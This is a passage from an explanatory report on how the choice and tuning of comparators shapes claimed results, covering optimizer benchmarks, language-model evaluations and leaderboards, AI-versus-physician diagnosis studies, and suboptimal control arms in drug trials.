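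Giving every optimizer the same settings would have been unfair. Weight decay, a hyperparameter that keeps a network's weights from growing too large, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer, so a shared value would have handicapped at least one of them.

Work from 2026 supports the criticism of the baselines but not every prediction that Wen and colleagues made. They predicted from the falling speed-up that Muon, one of the best rivals, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon and Soap consistently beat AdamW on models with up to 72 billion parameters. This does not directly refute the prediction, because their models processed up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per training step, and AdamW performs worse with that many tokens per step. They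 also set the learning rates by a rule that equalises the typical size of each optimizer's adjustments, which may not have suited AdamW as well as separate tuning would.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a sequel to the 2025 study, again found a speed-up of about 10% for plain Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A new variant achieved 20 to 30%, and its lead grew with longer training. The variant also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but that result is weaker evidence because the researchers chose both optimizers' hyperparameters by hand.

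The ranking can also depend on which resource is held equal. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 configurations each of AdamW and Muon on four small tasks. With equal data, Muon won all 20 test comparisons. With equal training time, Muon still won on images, but AdamW was 3 to 7% better on language because Muon's calculations took more than half the training time. The researchers used a standard implementation on a single processor and warn against applying the timings to large models.

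*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) shows how researchers can justify leaving a setting untuned. Muon has a second learning rate, which the researchers copied from the tuned AdamW. When they tested this shortcut on small models, it raised Muon's error by at most 0.016. Muon's lead over AdamW ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, so tuning the setting would not have changed the winner.

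Secondary sources still repeat the original claims. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives Muon's claimed efficiency as about twice that of AdamW. It also reports that the developers of the language models GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 adopted Muon, which suggests that they saw a benefit, but not that it was twofold.

### Language models on graphs

*Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, October 2026) tested newer claims in which the complex model is a large language model. The task is to classify linked items that contain text, such as scientific papers that cite each other. The model has to infer each paper's field from its text, its citation links and the known fields of other papers.

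Podstawski recovered the divisions into training, validation and test data from three recent studies, which gave 24 tasks. He then tuned four cheap baselines with 50 trials each and selected configurations only on validation data:

- a logistic regression on weighted word counts, which ignores the links;
- a similar regression that also uses the words of linked items;
- Correct & Smooth, which adjusts the first regression's predictions using the known labels of linked items;
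- a small neural network that receives each text as a list of numbers from an existing language model and ignores the links.

He compared each with the highest average accuracy that the relevant study reported for any method based on a large language model. For two tasks, the study gave no measure of variation, so he could test significance on only 22.

| Baseline | Median gap to the published result | Within 3 points or better | Significantly worse | Significantly better |
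|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 5.5 points | 3 of 24 | 17 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Word counts with linked items | 3.0 points | 12 of 24 | 16 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Correct & Smooth | 2.3 points | 15 of 24 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Small network | 2.8 points | 12 of 24 | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

Correct & Smooth came closest, but the published result was still significantly higher on 12 of the 22 tasks. Some of these leads were small. On one set of computer products, the lead was only 1.5 points, but it was significant because the published method's accuracy hardly varied between runs. The language model clearly helped on two tasks with Reddit data, where the published method led by almost 11 points.

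A regulator's verdict would depend on the margin it required. If a method had to lead by more than three points, the published methods would fail on 15 of the 24 tasks, going by the estimates alone. If any significant lead were enough, they would pass on 12 of the 22 tasks that Podstawski could test. The baselines take little compute, but they are not interpretable, since even the regressions can use thousands of words.

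Each baseline was compared with whichever of several published methods had the best test score, which made the comparison demanding for the baselines. But Podstawski used the published figures for the language models and did not rerun them, and further tuning might have improved their results. His results therefore show how the published claims compare with a tuned baseline. They do not show which method is best when both get the same tuning effort.

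### Copied figures and errors in the code

Podstawski also read the code that several research teams had released. He could not always confirm that this code had produced the published tables, so he identified risks but did not prove that particular results are wrong.

One of the three studies, on a method called KCoT, reported 32 baseline figures identical to those in an earlier paper on a method called LLaGA. The KCoT paper mentions that it adopts LLaGA's settings, but Podstawski found no statement that it had copied the figures. Copying can be legitimate if the data and settings match. But a copied figure reflects only the effort of whoever first ran the baseline, while researchers can keep tuning their own new method.

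The choice of source for a rival's score can matter more than tuning. One paper reported an accuracy of 94.23% for GraphGPT and another reported 81.76% on the same data split. The papers do not document matching configurations, so the 12.5-point difference does not show that GraphGPT is unstable. But an author who copied the lower figure could claim a large gain over GraphGPT with a method that scored 90%.

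In the code for LLM4HeG, another of the three studies, two hyperparameters were selected by their accuracy on the test set. Podstawski tried this with three simpler models on five datasets and found that it raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average and by 0.91 at most. The small effect fits the arithmetic above, because selecting on the test set adds only luck, and real differences between configurations would have appeared anyway. He does not assume that the effect would be equally small for the full method.

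An error in the code can weaken a baseline far more. Researchers had reported that models using only the text of scientific papers in the Cora dataset classified fewer than 30% correctly, and concluded that the citation links were enough for the task. Their released code paired texts from one file with labels from another that was in a different order, so most papers had the wrong label. Podstawski's regression on word counts got 29.1% right with the mismatched files and 80.9% with the correct order.

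### Under-tuning the complex model

A critic who wants the simple model to win can tune it carefully and leave the complex one at its default settings. A small tuning budget can also favor the simple model, even when both models get the same one. In the sentence-sorting experiment, a critic who allowed each model five tries would probably have concluded that the regression was better, although the network overtook it with more tuning.

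Akhtar and colleagues measured this effect for optimizers. They calculated how much worse a developer would do by trying a few randomly chosen configurations instead of all 23. With one configuration, the average shortfall was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With ten, it was 0.7% and 0.1%. Comparing the optimizers after trying one configuration each would therefore have understated Muon's quality more than AdamW's.

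Wen and colleagues think something similar happened in a rival benchmark, also from 2025, in which Muon did worse than two improved versions of AdamW. They attribute most of the disagreement to the other team using less data per training step. They also point out that the other team carried over learning rates from smaller models and did not tune them for every optimizer. Rendle and colleagues concede that the newer recommenders in their own audit might also have improved with more careful tuning.

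The problem makes reviews of published comparisons hard to interpret. In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for predicting medical outcomes. Machine learning had no advantage on average in the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, but it performed better in the 137 at high risk, as one would expect if poor methods had created the advantage. But the review relied on models that other researchers had built, and some of them may have tuned the machine learning models badly. Half of the studies also had about 1,250 patients or fewer, which may be too few for a flexible model to learn anything that a regression would miss.

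If the complex model is under-tuned, a regulator could reject a system that would have predicted better. Dogde and colleagues suggest that if the winning model had the smaller tuning budget, tuning it more would not change the result, but if it had the larger budget, the lead might come from the model, the budget or both. To apply this rule, an auditor would need the number of trials for each model and would have to find it in the developer's records, because papers seldom report it. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% reported how many configurations the researchers had tried.

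## Comparisons involving language models, agents and human experts

Developers often compare finished language models without further training. The scores still depend on the prompt, the number of attempts counted, the program that extracts answers from the model's text, the tools the model can use, and the time and money it may spend. Favoring one model on any of these can put it ahead, just as unequal hyperparameter tuning can.

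### Unequal conditions without training

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt, and its attempts are independent. If it gets two attempts and only one has to be correct, it scores 84%, because the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A developer could give one copy of the model two attempts per question and an identical copy only one, then report a 24-point lead for the first.

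Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that always gets the same 60% of questions right, and always fails the rest, would score 60% however often it tried. Counting the best attempt also makes sense only if somebody can tell which attempt is right. A programmer can run tests on two versions of a program, but a doctor who receives two diagnoses doesn't know which to believe. A majority vote avoids this problem but raises the score less. On yes-or-no questions, the majority of three independent attempts, each with a 60% chance of being right, would be right 64.8% of the time.

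Google launched its Gemini model with an unequal comparison, according to Leech and colleagues. Gemini's score used the majority answer from 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, while GPT-4 Turbo's used no voting. Leech and colleagues also report that one early Llama model scored about 30% lower on a general knowledge test with one standard testing program than with two others, because the programs formatted the prompts slightly differently.

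Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured such effects on mathematics tests by changing one condition at a time:

| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random starting value | Standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs |
| Temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words | Up to 15 points |
| Cut-off for excluding unlikely words | Up to 8 points |
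| Computer hardware | Up to 8 points |
| Testing program | Usually 1 to 2 points, but 4.5 for one model |

The effects were largest on small tests. The test drawn from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. A tight limit on answer length also lowered scores by cutting models off before they had finished.

As with optimizers, identical settings can put one model at a disadvantage. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend tuning settings such as temperature separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests. But a developer who is allowed to choose a different prompt for each model can choose a poor one for the competing model.

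### Starting models that scored too low

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, usually the correct ones. To show that it improves reasoning, researchers compare the trained model with the same model before training. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers making this claim. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model that was well below the score in its developer's release or in standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had when others tested the starting model properly.

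Unsuitable prompts, temperatures and length limits may lower a baseline model's score, as may a marking program that fails to recognise correct answers. If training mainly teaches a model to put its answer where the marking program can find it, the score rises but the model's mathematics may not improve. A better prompt or marking program could produce the same gain without training.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that even random rewards raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for rewarding correct answers. It reported a starting accuracy of about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model on the same 500 problems. Measured from the higher figure, the gains shrink to about 6 points for random rewards and 13 or 14 for rewarding correct answers.

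This subtraction may understate the gain from training, because the better testing conditions might also have raised the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not retest the trained models. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, call this an attempted replication, which overstates what the comparison involved. It shows that the papers' evidence was inadequate, but not how much the training helped. The standardised figures are not fully independent, because Prabhu also co-wrote the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

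That study retested many trained models under common conditions. The OpenRS models had reportedly gained 10 to 15% on several tests. In the retest, their starting model averaged 28.7% over ten runs on the 2024 competition problems, and the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of these improvements was significant. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same starting model, reached 37.0% and also improved significantly on other tests.

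Reinforcement learning clearly helped the Qwen mathematics model, with one method raising its score from 64.3% to 79.4%. However, that was still below the 82.9% scored by a version trained to follow instructions, which Qwen's developer had also released for anyone to download.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found in *Mirage or Method?* that some of the strangest results appear mainly when the model is already good at the task, while ordinary reinforcement learning also works on harder tasks.

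### Private tests before a public ranking

A public leaderboard seems to prevent developers from weakening rival models in a comparison, because someone else runs it. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. To measure how much a second submission could raise a score, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model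 scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the leaderboard had not shown them to be different. It also objects that the researchers arbitrarily chose the spread between versions in the study's simulation. The study reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

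A rough calculation gives a figure between these estimates. The intervals for the identical copies extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. If a company submitted 27 identical copies with that uncertainty, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average. New votes would remove this luck, as LMArena says, but they would not remove the part of a lead that comes from real differences between versions, as with tuning.

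LMArena says that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it published its policy in 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and suspect that only some companies knew about the option. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

The version of a model that wins a comparison may also differ from the one people can use. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its ranked Llama 4 model was an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version separately.

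### Reading and steering a model's internals

Some researchers try to detect or change what a language model is doing using its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Researchers hope each feature will match a recognisable concept, so that they can detect the concept by checking whether the feature is active, or steer the model towards it by strengthening the feature.

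Both uses have simple baselines. Researchers can detect a concept by fitting a linear probe, which is a regression on the model's original activations, and they can steer the model by asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared detection methods on 113 datasets, including under conditions where they expected autoencoders to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Autoencoders performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting steered models better than any method that worked on their internals, and that autoencoders were not competitive at steering or detection.

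The comparisons had not always shown autoencoders at their best. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov improved steering two- to threefold by discarding features that had little effect on the model's output. This made autoencoders competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. Autoencoders may also be useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for because, unlike probes, they don't need labelled examples of the concept. The 2025 comparisons did not settle whether they are useful for this.

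### Agents and plain models

An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, often using tools such as a web browser. Agents usually call the model many times, so they take longer, cost more and have more chances to correct a mistake than a plain model that answers once.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared published agents with a simple loop on 164 short programming problems. The loop ran the model again, at a higher temperature, whenever its program failed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best agents, one of which cost more than 50 times as much. The models in that study are now obsolete, but a plain model given several tries is still an obvious comparator for a new agent.

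*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested five methods in which several copies of a model debate a question. The methods often failed to beat a single model that reasoned step by step, or a majority vote over that model's answers, even when the debates used much more computation.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, December 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same tools and token budget. A team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams can therefore have an advantage on the same token budget, but a developer can also choose tasks that favour them.

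Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a case where the comparator affects what the result means. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) had one language model play a panel of five doctors. One role keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another argues against the favourite, and another looks for cheaper tests. They ran the panel on o3, an OpenAI model, and compared it with o3 using a short plain prompt:

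| How they used o3 | Accuracy | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a spending limit | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Panel without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels and a final choice | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A single panel without a limit was 3.3 points more accurate than plain o3, but this gain was not statistically significant. The gain from several panels was significant, but they had more attempts than plain o3. A closer comparator would be several runs of plain o3, with the final answer chosen in the same way.

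The saving is more impressive, but the plain prompt put o3 at a disadvantage. It instructed o3 to request enough tests to reach a diagnosis and did not mention cost, while the panel had a role for saving money. Some of the saving may therefore come from telling the model that cost matters, which one more sentence in the plain prompt could have done. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by 11 points on average, with larger gains for weaker models.

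### Choosing the human experts

Human experts are difficult to specify as comparators because the result depends on who takes part, what they may use and how hard they try. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* and found shortcomings in how researchers had obtained and reported them. Their checklist covers study design, participant recruitment, analysis and reporting, which lets readers see what a phrase such as "human-level" refers to.

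Recruitment alone can decide the verdict. In a study of skin lesions published in June 2026, Anriot, Thomas and colleagues compared three AI systems with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases, as Dermatology Times reports. HCPLive (2026) gives the accuracies:

| Group or system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| Best AI system | 72.2% |
| Physicians with under 3 years of experience | 68.2% |
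| Second AI system | 66.3% |
| Third AI system | 56.7% |

The best system beat the novice physicians but lost to the experts, so a company testing it against only one group would have reached a different conclusion about whether it beats physicians depending on which group it recruited.

The number of experts matters too. The novices' scores had a standard deviation of 7.6 points. If a researcher recruited three such physicians at random, their average would have a standard error of 7.6 / √3, or about 4.4 points, which is more than the best system's lead over the novices. Testing the three on thousands of cases would not remove the uncertainty about how well they represent other physicians.

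*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) compared an AI system with small groups of clinicians (three junior, three intermediate and three senior) on 110 cases of rare disease. Both sides received the same patient records, but the AI system could also retrieve medical knowledge from a database, while the clinicians had no references or tools. Doctors would normally look up a rare disease, so the test probably understates how well they do in practice.

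Pay and instructions influence how much effort human experts make. Experts paid a fixed fee per case earn more by working faster, and a bonus for each correct diagnosis encourages them to take care. A researcher who wants a weak human baseline could pay by the case and set no minimum time.

### Microsoft's system against physicians

Microsoft announced in 2025 that MAI-DxO diagnosed difficult cases four times as accurately as physicians (80% correct, compared with 20%). Nori and colleagues built the test from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them partly because they are hard. The system or the physician began with a few sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A separate language model supplied the results, inventing plausible ones when the published case had none.

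The comparison group was 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked alone and could not use search engines, language models or other outside sources. Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible, without a time limit. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

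Microsoft said it imposed the ban because the original cases are online, so a physician with a search engine might have found the answer. It added that some search engines display AI-written summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the physicians' own ability.

The first reason is sound, but it does not justify a ban on every source. Microsoft could have supplied an offline library of textbooks and guidelines that left out the published cases. The first reason also does not explain why the doctors could not consult colleagues or specialists. Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases covered so many fields, but they acknowledge that generalists might refer complex cases to specialists, and they ask whether researchers should compare such systems with whole hospital teams. Their test compared a simulated panel of five doctors with one real doctor.

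These restrictions probably do not account for the whole lead. The best physician got 41% right, about half the system's score. Even if books and advice had doubled the physicians' average, it would have been only about 40%. The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the system's headline figure covers all 304. This difference did not inflate the lead, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

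The test does not show how the system would perform in an ordinary clinic. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there.

*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, down from four times in the original version. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system also outperformed generalists on emergency department admissions, though still in a controlled benchmark.

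Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a separate study of real emergency cases, in which researchers tested an AI model at a Boston hospital at three stages, from a patient's arrival to admission. The model had only the health records available to the physicians at the time, and it outperformed two experienced physicians overall. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports scores of 67% for the model, developed by OpenAI, and 55% for physicians. Two physicians are too few to represent the profession, but the result shows that a language model can outperform physicians who have their usual information.

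*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested PULSE, an agent that searches the medical literature. PULSE beat trainee doctors and junior specialists but only matched senior specialists. The physicians' accuracy fell as diseases became rarer, while the agent's stayed stable, so a test made up mostly of rare diseases would have favoured the agent.

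## How clinical trials choose, weaken and regulate the comparator

The company that makes a new drug usually designs the trial that compares it with another treatment, so it faces much the same temptation as a model developer to choose a weak comparator. Medical researchers have studied such comparisons for decades, and regulators have written rules for them.

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or the comparator, and those who receive the comparator form the control arm. Randomisation makes the two groups similar on average, so any difference in their results comes from the treatments or from luck, but it does not ensure that the comparator is a good one.

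### What the control arm receives

A placebo is an inert imitation of a treatment, such as a pill with no drug in it. An active comparator is a treatment that has an effect of its own. The standard of care is the treatment doctors would normally give patients with the same condition, usually following clinical guidelines. It may be one drug, a combination, or only relief of symptoms if nothing better exists.

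The choice of comparator determines what a trial can show. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients improve on a placebo, 60 on an established drug and 50 on a new one. A trial that compared the new drug only with the placebo would show a benefit of 20 percentage points, but not that patients are more likely to improve on the established drug.

Molto, Tibau and colleagues (2022), in *Association between control group therapy and magnitude of clinical benefit*, examined 174 comparisons behind American approvals of drugs for solid tumours. The control arm received only a placebo or supportive care in 52 of them, and an active cancer treatment in the other 122. In 34 of those 122, both arms received the same active treatment, with the new drug added in one arm and a placebo in the other. This add-on design isolates what the new drug contributes, much as changing one component at a time does in machine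 learning, but it cannot show whether the shared treatment was the right one.

### Ways to weaken a comparator

The simplest way to weaken a comparator is to pick a treatment that guidelines no longer recommend. *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chinese trial for patients with HER2-positive breast cancer, whose tumours carry large amounts of the protein HER2. The control arm received a placebo and a chemotherapy drug, although a 2015 guideline listed drugs that target HER2 as the preferred treatment.

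A company can also test a good comparator but mix its results with those of a bad one. Johansen and Gøtzsche (1999), in *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents*, found this when they combined trials of fluconazole and amphotericin B, two drugs against fungal infections, in cancer patients with weakened immune systems. In three large trials, which accounted for 43% of the patients, researchers had pooled the results for amphotericin B with those for nystatin, a drug known not to work in such patients. Suppose that amphotericin B succeeds in 90% of patients, nystatin in 70% and fluconazole in 85%. If the first two groups are equally large, their pooled rate is 80%, so fluconazole looks five points better than the comparator even though it is five points worse than amphotericin B.

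The trials also used the wrong route for amphotericin B. They gave it by mouth to 79% of the patients, although the body absorbs it poorly that way and doctors usually give it through a vein. When Johansen and Gøtzsche combined 13 trials, fluconazole and amphotericin B had similar effects despite this disadvantage. Pfizer, which made fluconazole, had sponsored the three large trials. Neither Pfizer nor the researchers who ran those trials supplied separate results for amphotericin B and nystatin.

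*Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole* (Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche, 2006) describes a similar history for Pfizer's next antifungal drug, voriconazole. One trial compared it with amphotericin B but did not require doctors to give the fluids and other medicines that make amphotericin B easier to tolerate. Patients took voriconazole for 77 days on average and amphotericin B for only 10. Because amphotericin B is toxic, some patients would probably have stopped taking it early even with these precautions, but nobody can tell how many. Jørgensen and colleagues read 18 articles that cited the trial's main conclusions, and none criticised its design.

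Trials can also weaken a comparator drug through its dose, which can be too low to work or high enough to cause side effects. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) found both faults in trials of newer schizophrenia drugs. Studies in the mid-1990s had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day. Higher doses caused more movement problems and worked no better. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials, while several competitors allowed up to 10 or 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg.

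Dose can affect how one drug compares with another. In *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, clozapine was not significantly better than risperidone overall, but it reduced symptoms by 6.6 points more on a standard scale in the two trials in which patients took more than 400 mg of clozapine a day on average. Results for this pair also varied with the sponsor, so dose may not fully explain the difference.

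Unequal doses do not prove that a company is cheating. They also occurred in CATIE, a large American trial of antipsychotics that received public money. Patients on ziprasidone took an average of 112.8 mg a day, which was 30% below the equivalent of the olanzapine dose, according to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*. Some critics therefore attribute olanzapine's better results to its relatively higher dose.

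The choice of patients can put a comparator at a disadvantage even when its dose is right. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of its newer rivals entered trials, so some patients had probably tried it already. Patients who had not improved on it were unlikely to improve the second time, but they might respond to a drug they had never taken. Heres and colleagues seldom found an explicit statement in trial reports of whether the researchers had excluded such patients.

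The last method is a lenient margin in a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is not much worse than the comparator. Heres and colleagues criticised two trials that would have accepted a new drug that reduced symptoms by just over 60% as much as the comparator. Patients in schizophrenia trials often improve on a placebo too. Suppose symptoms fall by 20 points on the comparator and by 12 on a placebo. The placebo would then achieve 60% of the comparator's reduction, so a margin set at that level would accept a drug that works no better than a placebo.

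### How often the sponsor's drug wins

Heres and colleagues asked two physicians to read the abstracts of 30 company-sponsored trials that compared these drugs with each other. The physicians did not know which drug was which or who had sponsored each trial. They judged that 27 of the 30 favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had sponsored them.

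Companies may well test drugs they have good reason to think are better, but this cannot explain why trials of the same two drugs contradict each other. Olanzapine and risperidone cannot each be better than the other unless the trials measured different things. Heres and colleagues could not prove that the faults they found caused the contradictions. They described most of the faults as subtle and saw no deliberate attempt to mislead.

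The later meta-analysis suggests that much of the bias was in the summaries. It combined 78 trials with 13,558 participants, using outcomes that its researchers had chosen in advance, and the results hardly changed when they left out company-sponsored trials. In two trials sponsored by the manufacturer of aripiprazole, for example, aripiprazole reduced symptoms by 5 points less than olanzapine. Readers who looked only at the abstracts could be misled even when the data were sound, as with the aftershock network, whose strongest rivals appeared in a figure but not in the abstract. The meta-analysis included only trials in which patients or assessors did not know who was taking which drug, so it may have left out the most biased ones.

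The pattern extends beyond psychiatry. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, took a random half of the randomised trials published in 2011 and found 319 that compared active treatments in at least 100 people. Companies had funded 182. After adjusting for size and design, the odds of a result favouring the new treatment were 2.8 times as high in company-funded trials as in the others. If 60% of the other trials favoured the new treatment, that ratio would mean about 81% of company-funded trials did.

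Company-funded non-inferiority and equivalence trials were especially likely to favour their sponsors, with 55 of 57 producing the desired result. But Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016), in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, examined 175 older non-inferiority comparisons and found a favourable result in 83%, with no important difference between companies and other funders. The design itself may therefore explain much of the success, though companies still benefit because they choose it more often.

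A Cochrane review of industry sponsorship, which Lundh and colleagues last updated in 2017, combined many studies and found that company-sponsored trials of drugs and devices were about 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked. The usual checks for bias, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were taking, did not explain the difference. Those checks do not cover the choice of comparator, so a trial with a weak comparator can pass them all.

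Rival manufacturers could check each other's doses if they sponsored trials together, but they rarely do. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (2010) examined 577 trials registered in 2006 by the 15 most active companies. Only 18 trials both compared treatments from different companies and had more than one company as sponsor. Flacco and colleagues found only three trials in which two companies jointly paid to compare their own drugs.

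### How common suboptimal control arms are

A control arm is suboptimal if its patients receive a treatment known to be worse than the best one available. Most counts of suboptimal control arms come from cancer research, where detailed guidelines show what doctors should have been giving when a trial began.

*Analysis of Control Arm Quality in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) covered American cancer drug approvals from January 2013 to July 2018. Of 95 approvals based on randomised trials, 16 relied on a suboptimal control. *Limitations in Clinical Trials Leading to Anticancer Drug Approvals* (Hilal, Gonzalez-Velez and Prasad, 2020), by a team that included two of the same researchers, covered June 2014 to July 2019 and found suboptimal controls in 31 of 122 superiority trials. The higher proportion does not show that trials got worse, because the periods overlap and the second study also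 searched for new uses of drugs already on the market.

In the largest of these studies, Zhang and colleagues took 453 late-stage cancer drug trials that Chinese ethics committees had approved between 2016 and 2021 and compared each control arm with the guidelines in force at the time. In 60 trials, the control arm did not meet the guidelines. The guideline did not recommend the comparator in 35 of these, it gave another treatment a higher recommendation in 21, and the comparator was not the specific regimen recommended in 4.

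| Study | What it examined | Suboptimal controls |
|---|---|---|
| *Analysis of Control Arm Quality in Randomized Clinical Trials* | 95 American approvals, 2013–2018 | 16 (17%) |
| Hilal and colleagues | 122 superiority trials behind American approvals, 2014–2019 | 31 (25%) |
| Molto and colleagues | 174 comparisons behind American approvals for solid tumours, 2012–2021 | 17 (10%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 453 Chinese trials, 2016–2021 | 60 (13%) |

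Part of the spread comes from differing definitions of a suboptimal control. Molto and colleagues counted a control as suboptimal only if an earlier randomised trial had shown it to be inferior. Hilal and colleagues also counted trials that stopped doctors from choosing another drug that might have been equally good, which is a milder fault. Nine of their 31 cases restricted doctors' choice in this way. In the other 22, the control arm received a treatment known or likely to be inferior, or went without a combination that patients should have had.

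The 60 Chinese trials planned to enrol 18,610 patients in mainland China, or 15% of the total for all 453 trials. Zhang and colleagues describe these patients as at risk of receiving suboptimal treatment, but the figure includes patients who would receive the new drug, so fewer would be in the control arms.

Recent papers on prostate cancer report similar faults. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (May 2026) criticises the use of placebo controls in trials of the hormone-blocking drugs abiraterone and enzalutamide in patients who had not yet had chemotherapy. *Twelve mutations, three trials, and five different labels* (December 2025) discusses trials that added a PARP inhibitor, which hinders tumour cells from repairing their DNA, to a hormone-blocking drug. Some control patients who had already taken one hormone-blocking drug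 received only another. The European regulator also had concerns about patients who had not had chemotherapy, and approved the combination only where chemotherapy is unsuitable. An earlier article, *Design issues with lutetium-177 PSMA-617 registration studies*, cites an analysis in which a third of randomised trials for cancers of the urinary and male reproductive organs had suboptimal controls.

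### Whether weak controls produced more wins

Zhang and colleagues found published results for 105 of their 453 trials. The new drug succeeded in all 12 trials with a suboptimal control and in 78 of the other 93 (84%). The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.208), so it could well be due to chance.

This does not show that weak controls make no difference, because the study had too few published results to have detected an excess of wins. All 12 trials succeeded, and even that was not enough for significance. If the true success rate were 84% in both groups, 12 out of 12 would still happen about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 74% to 100%.

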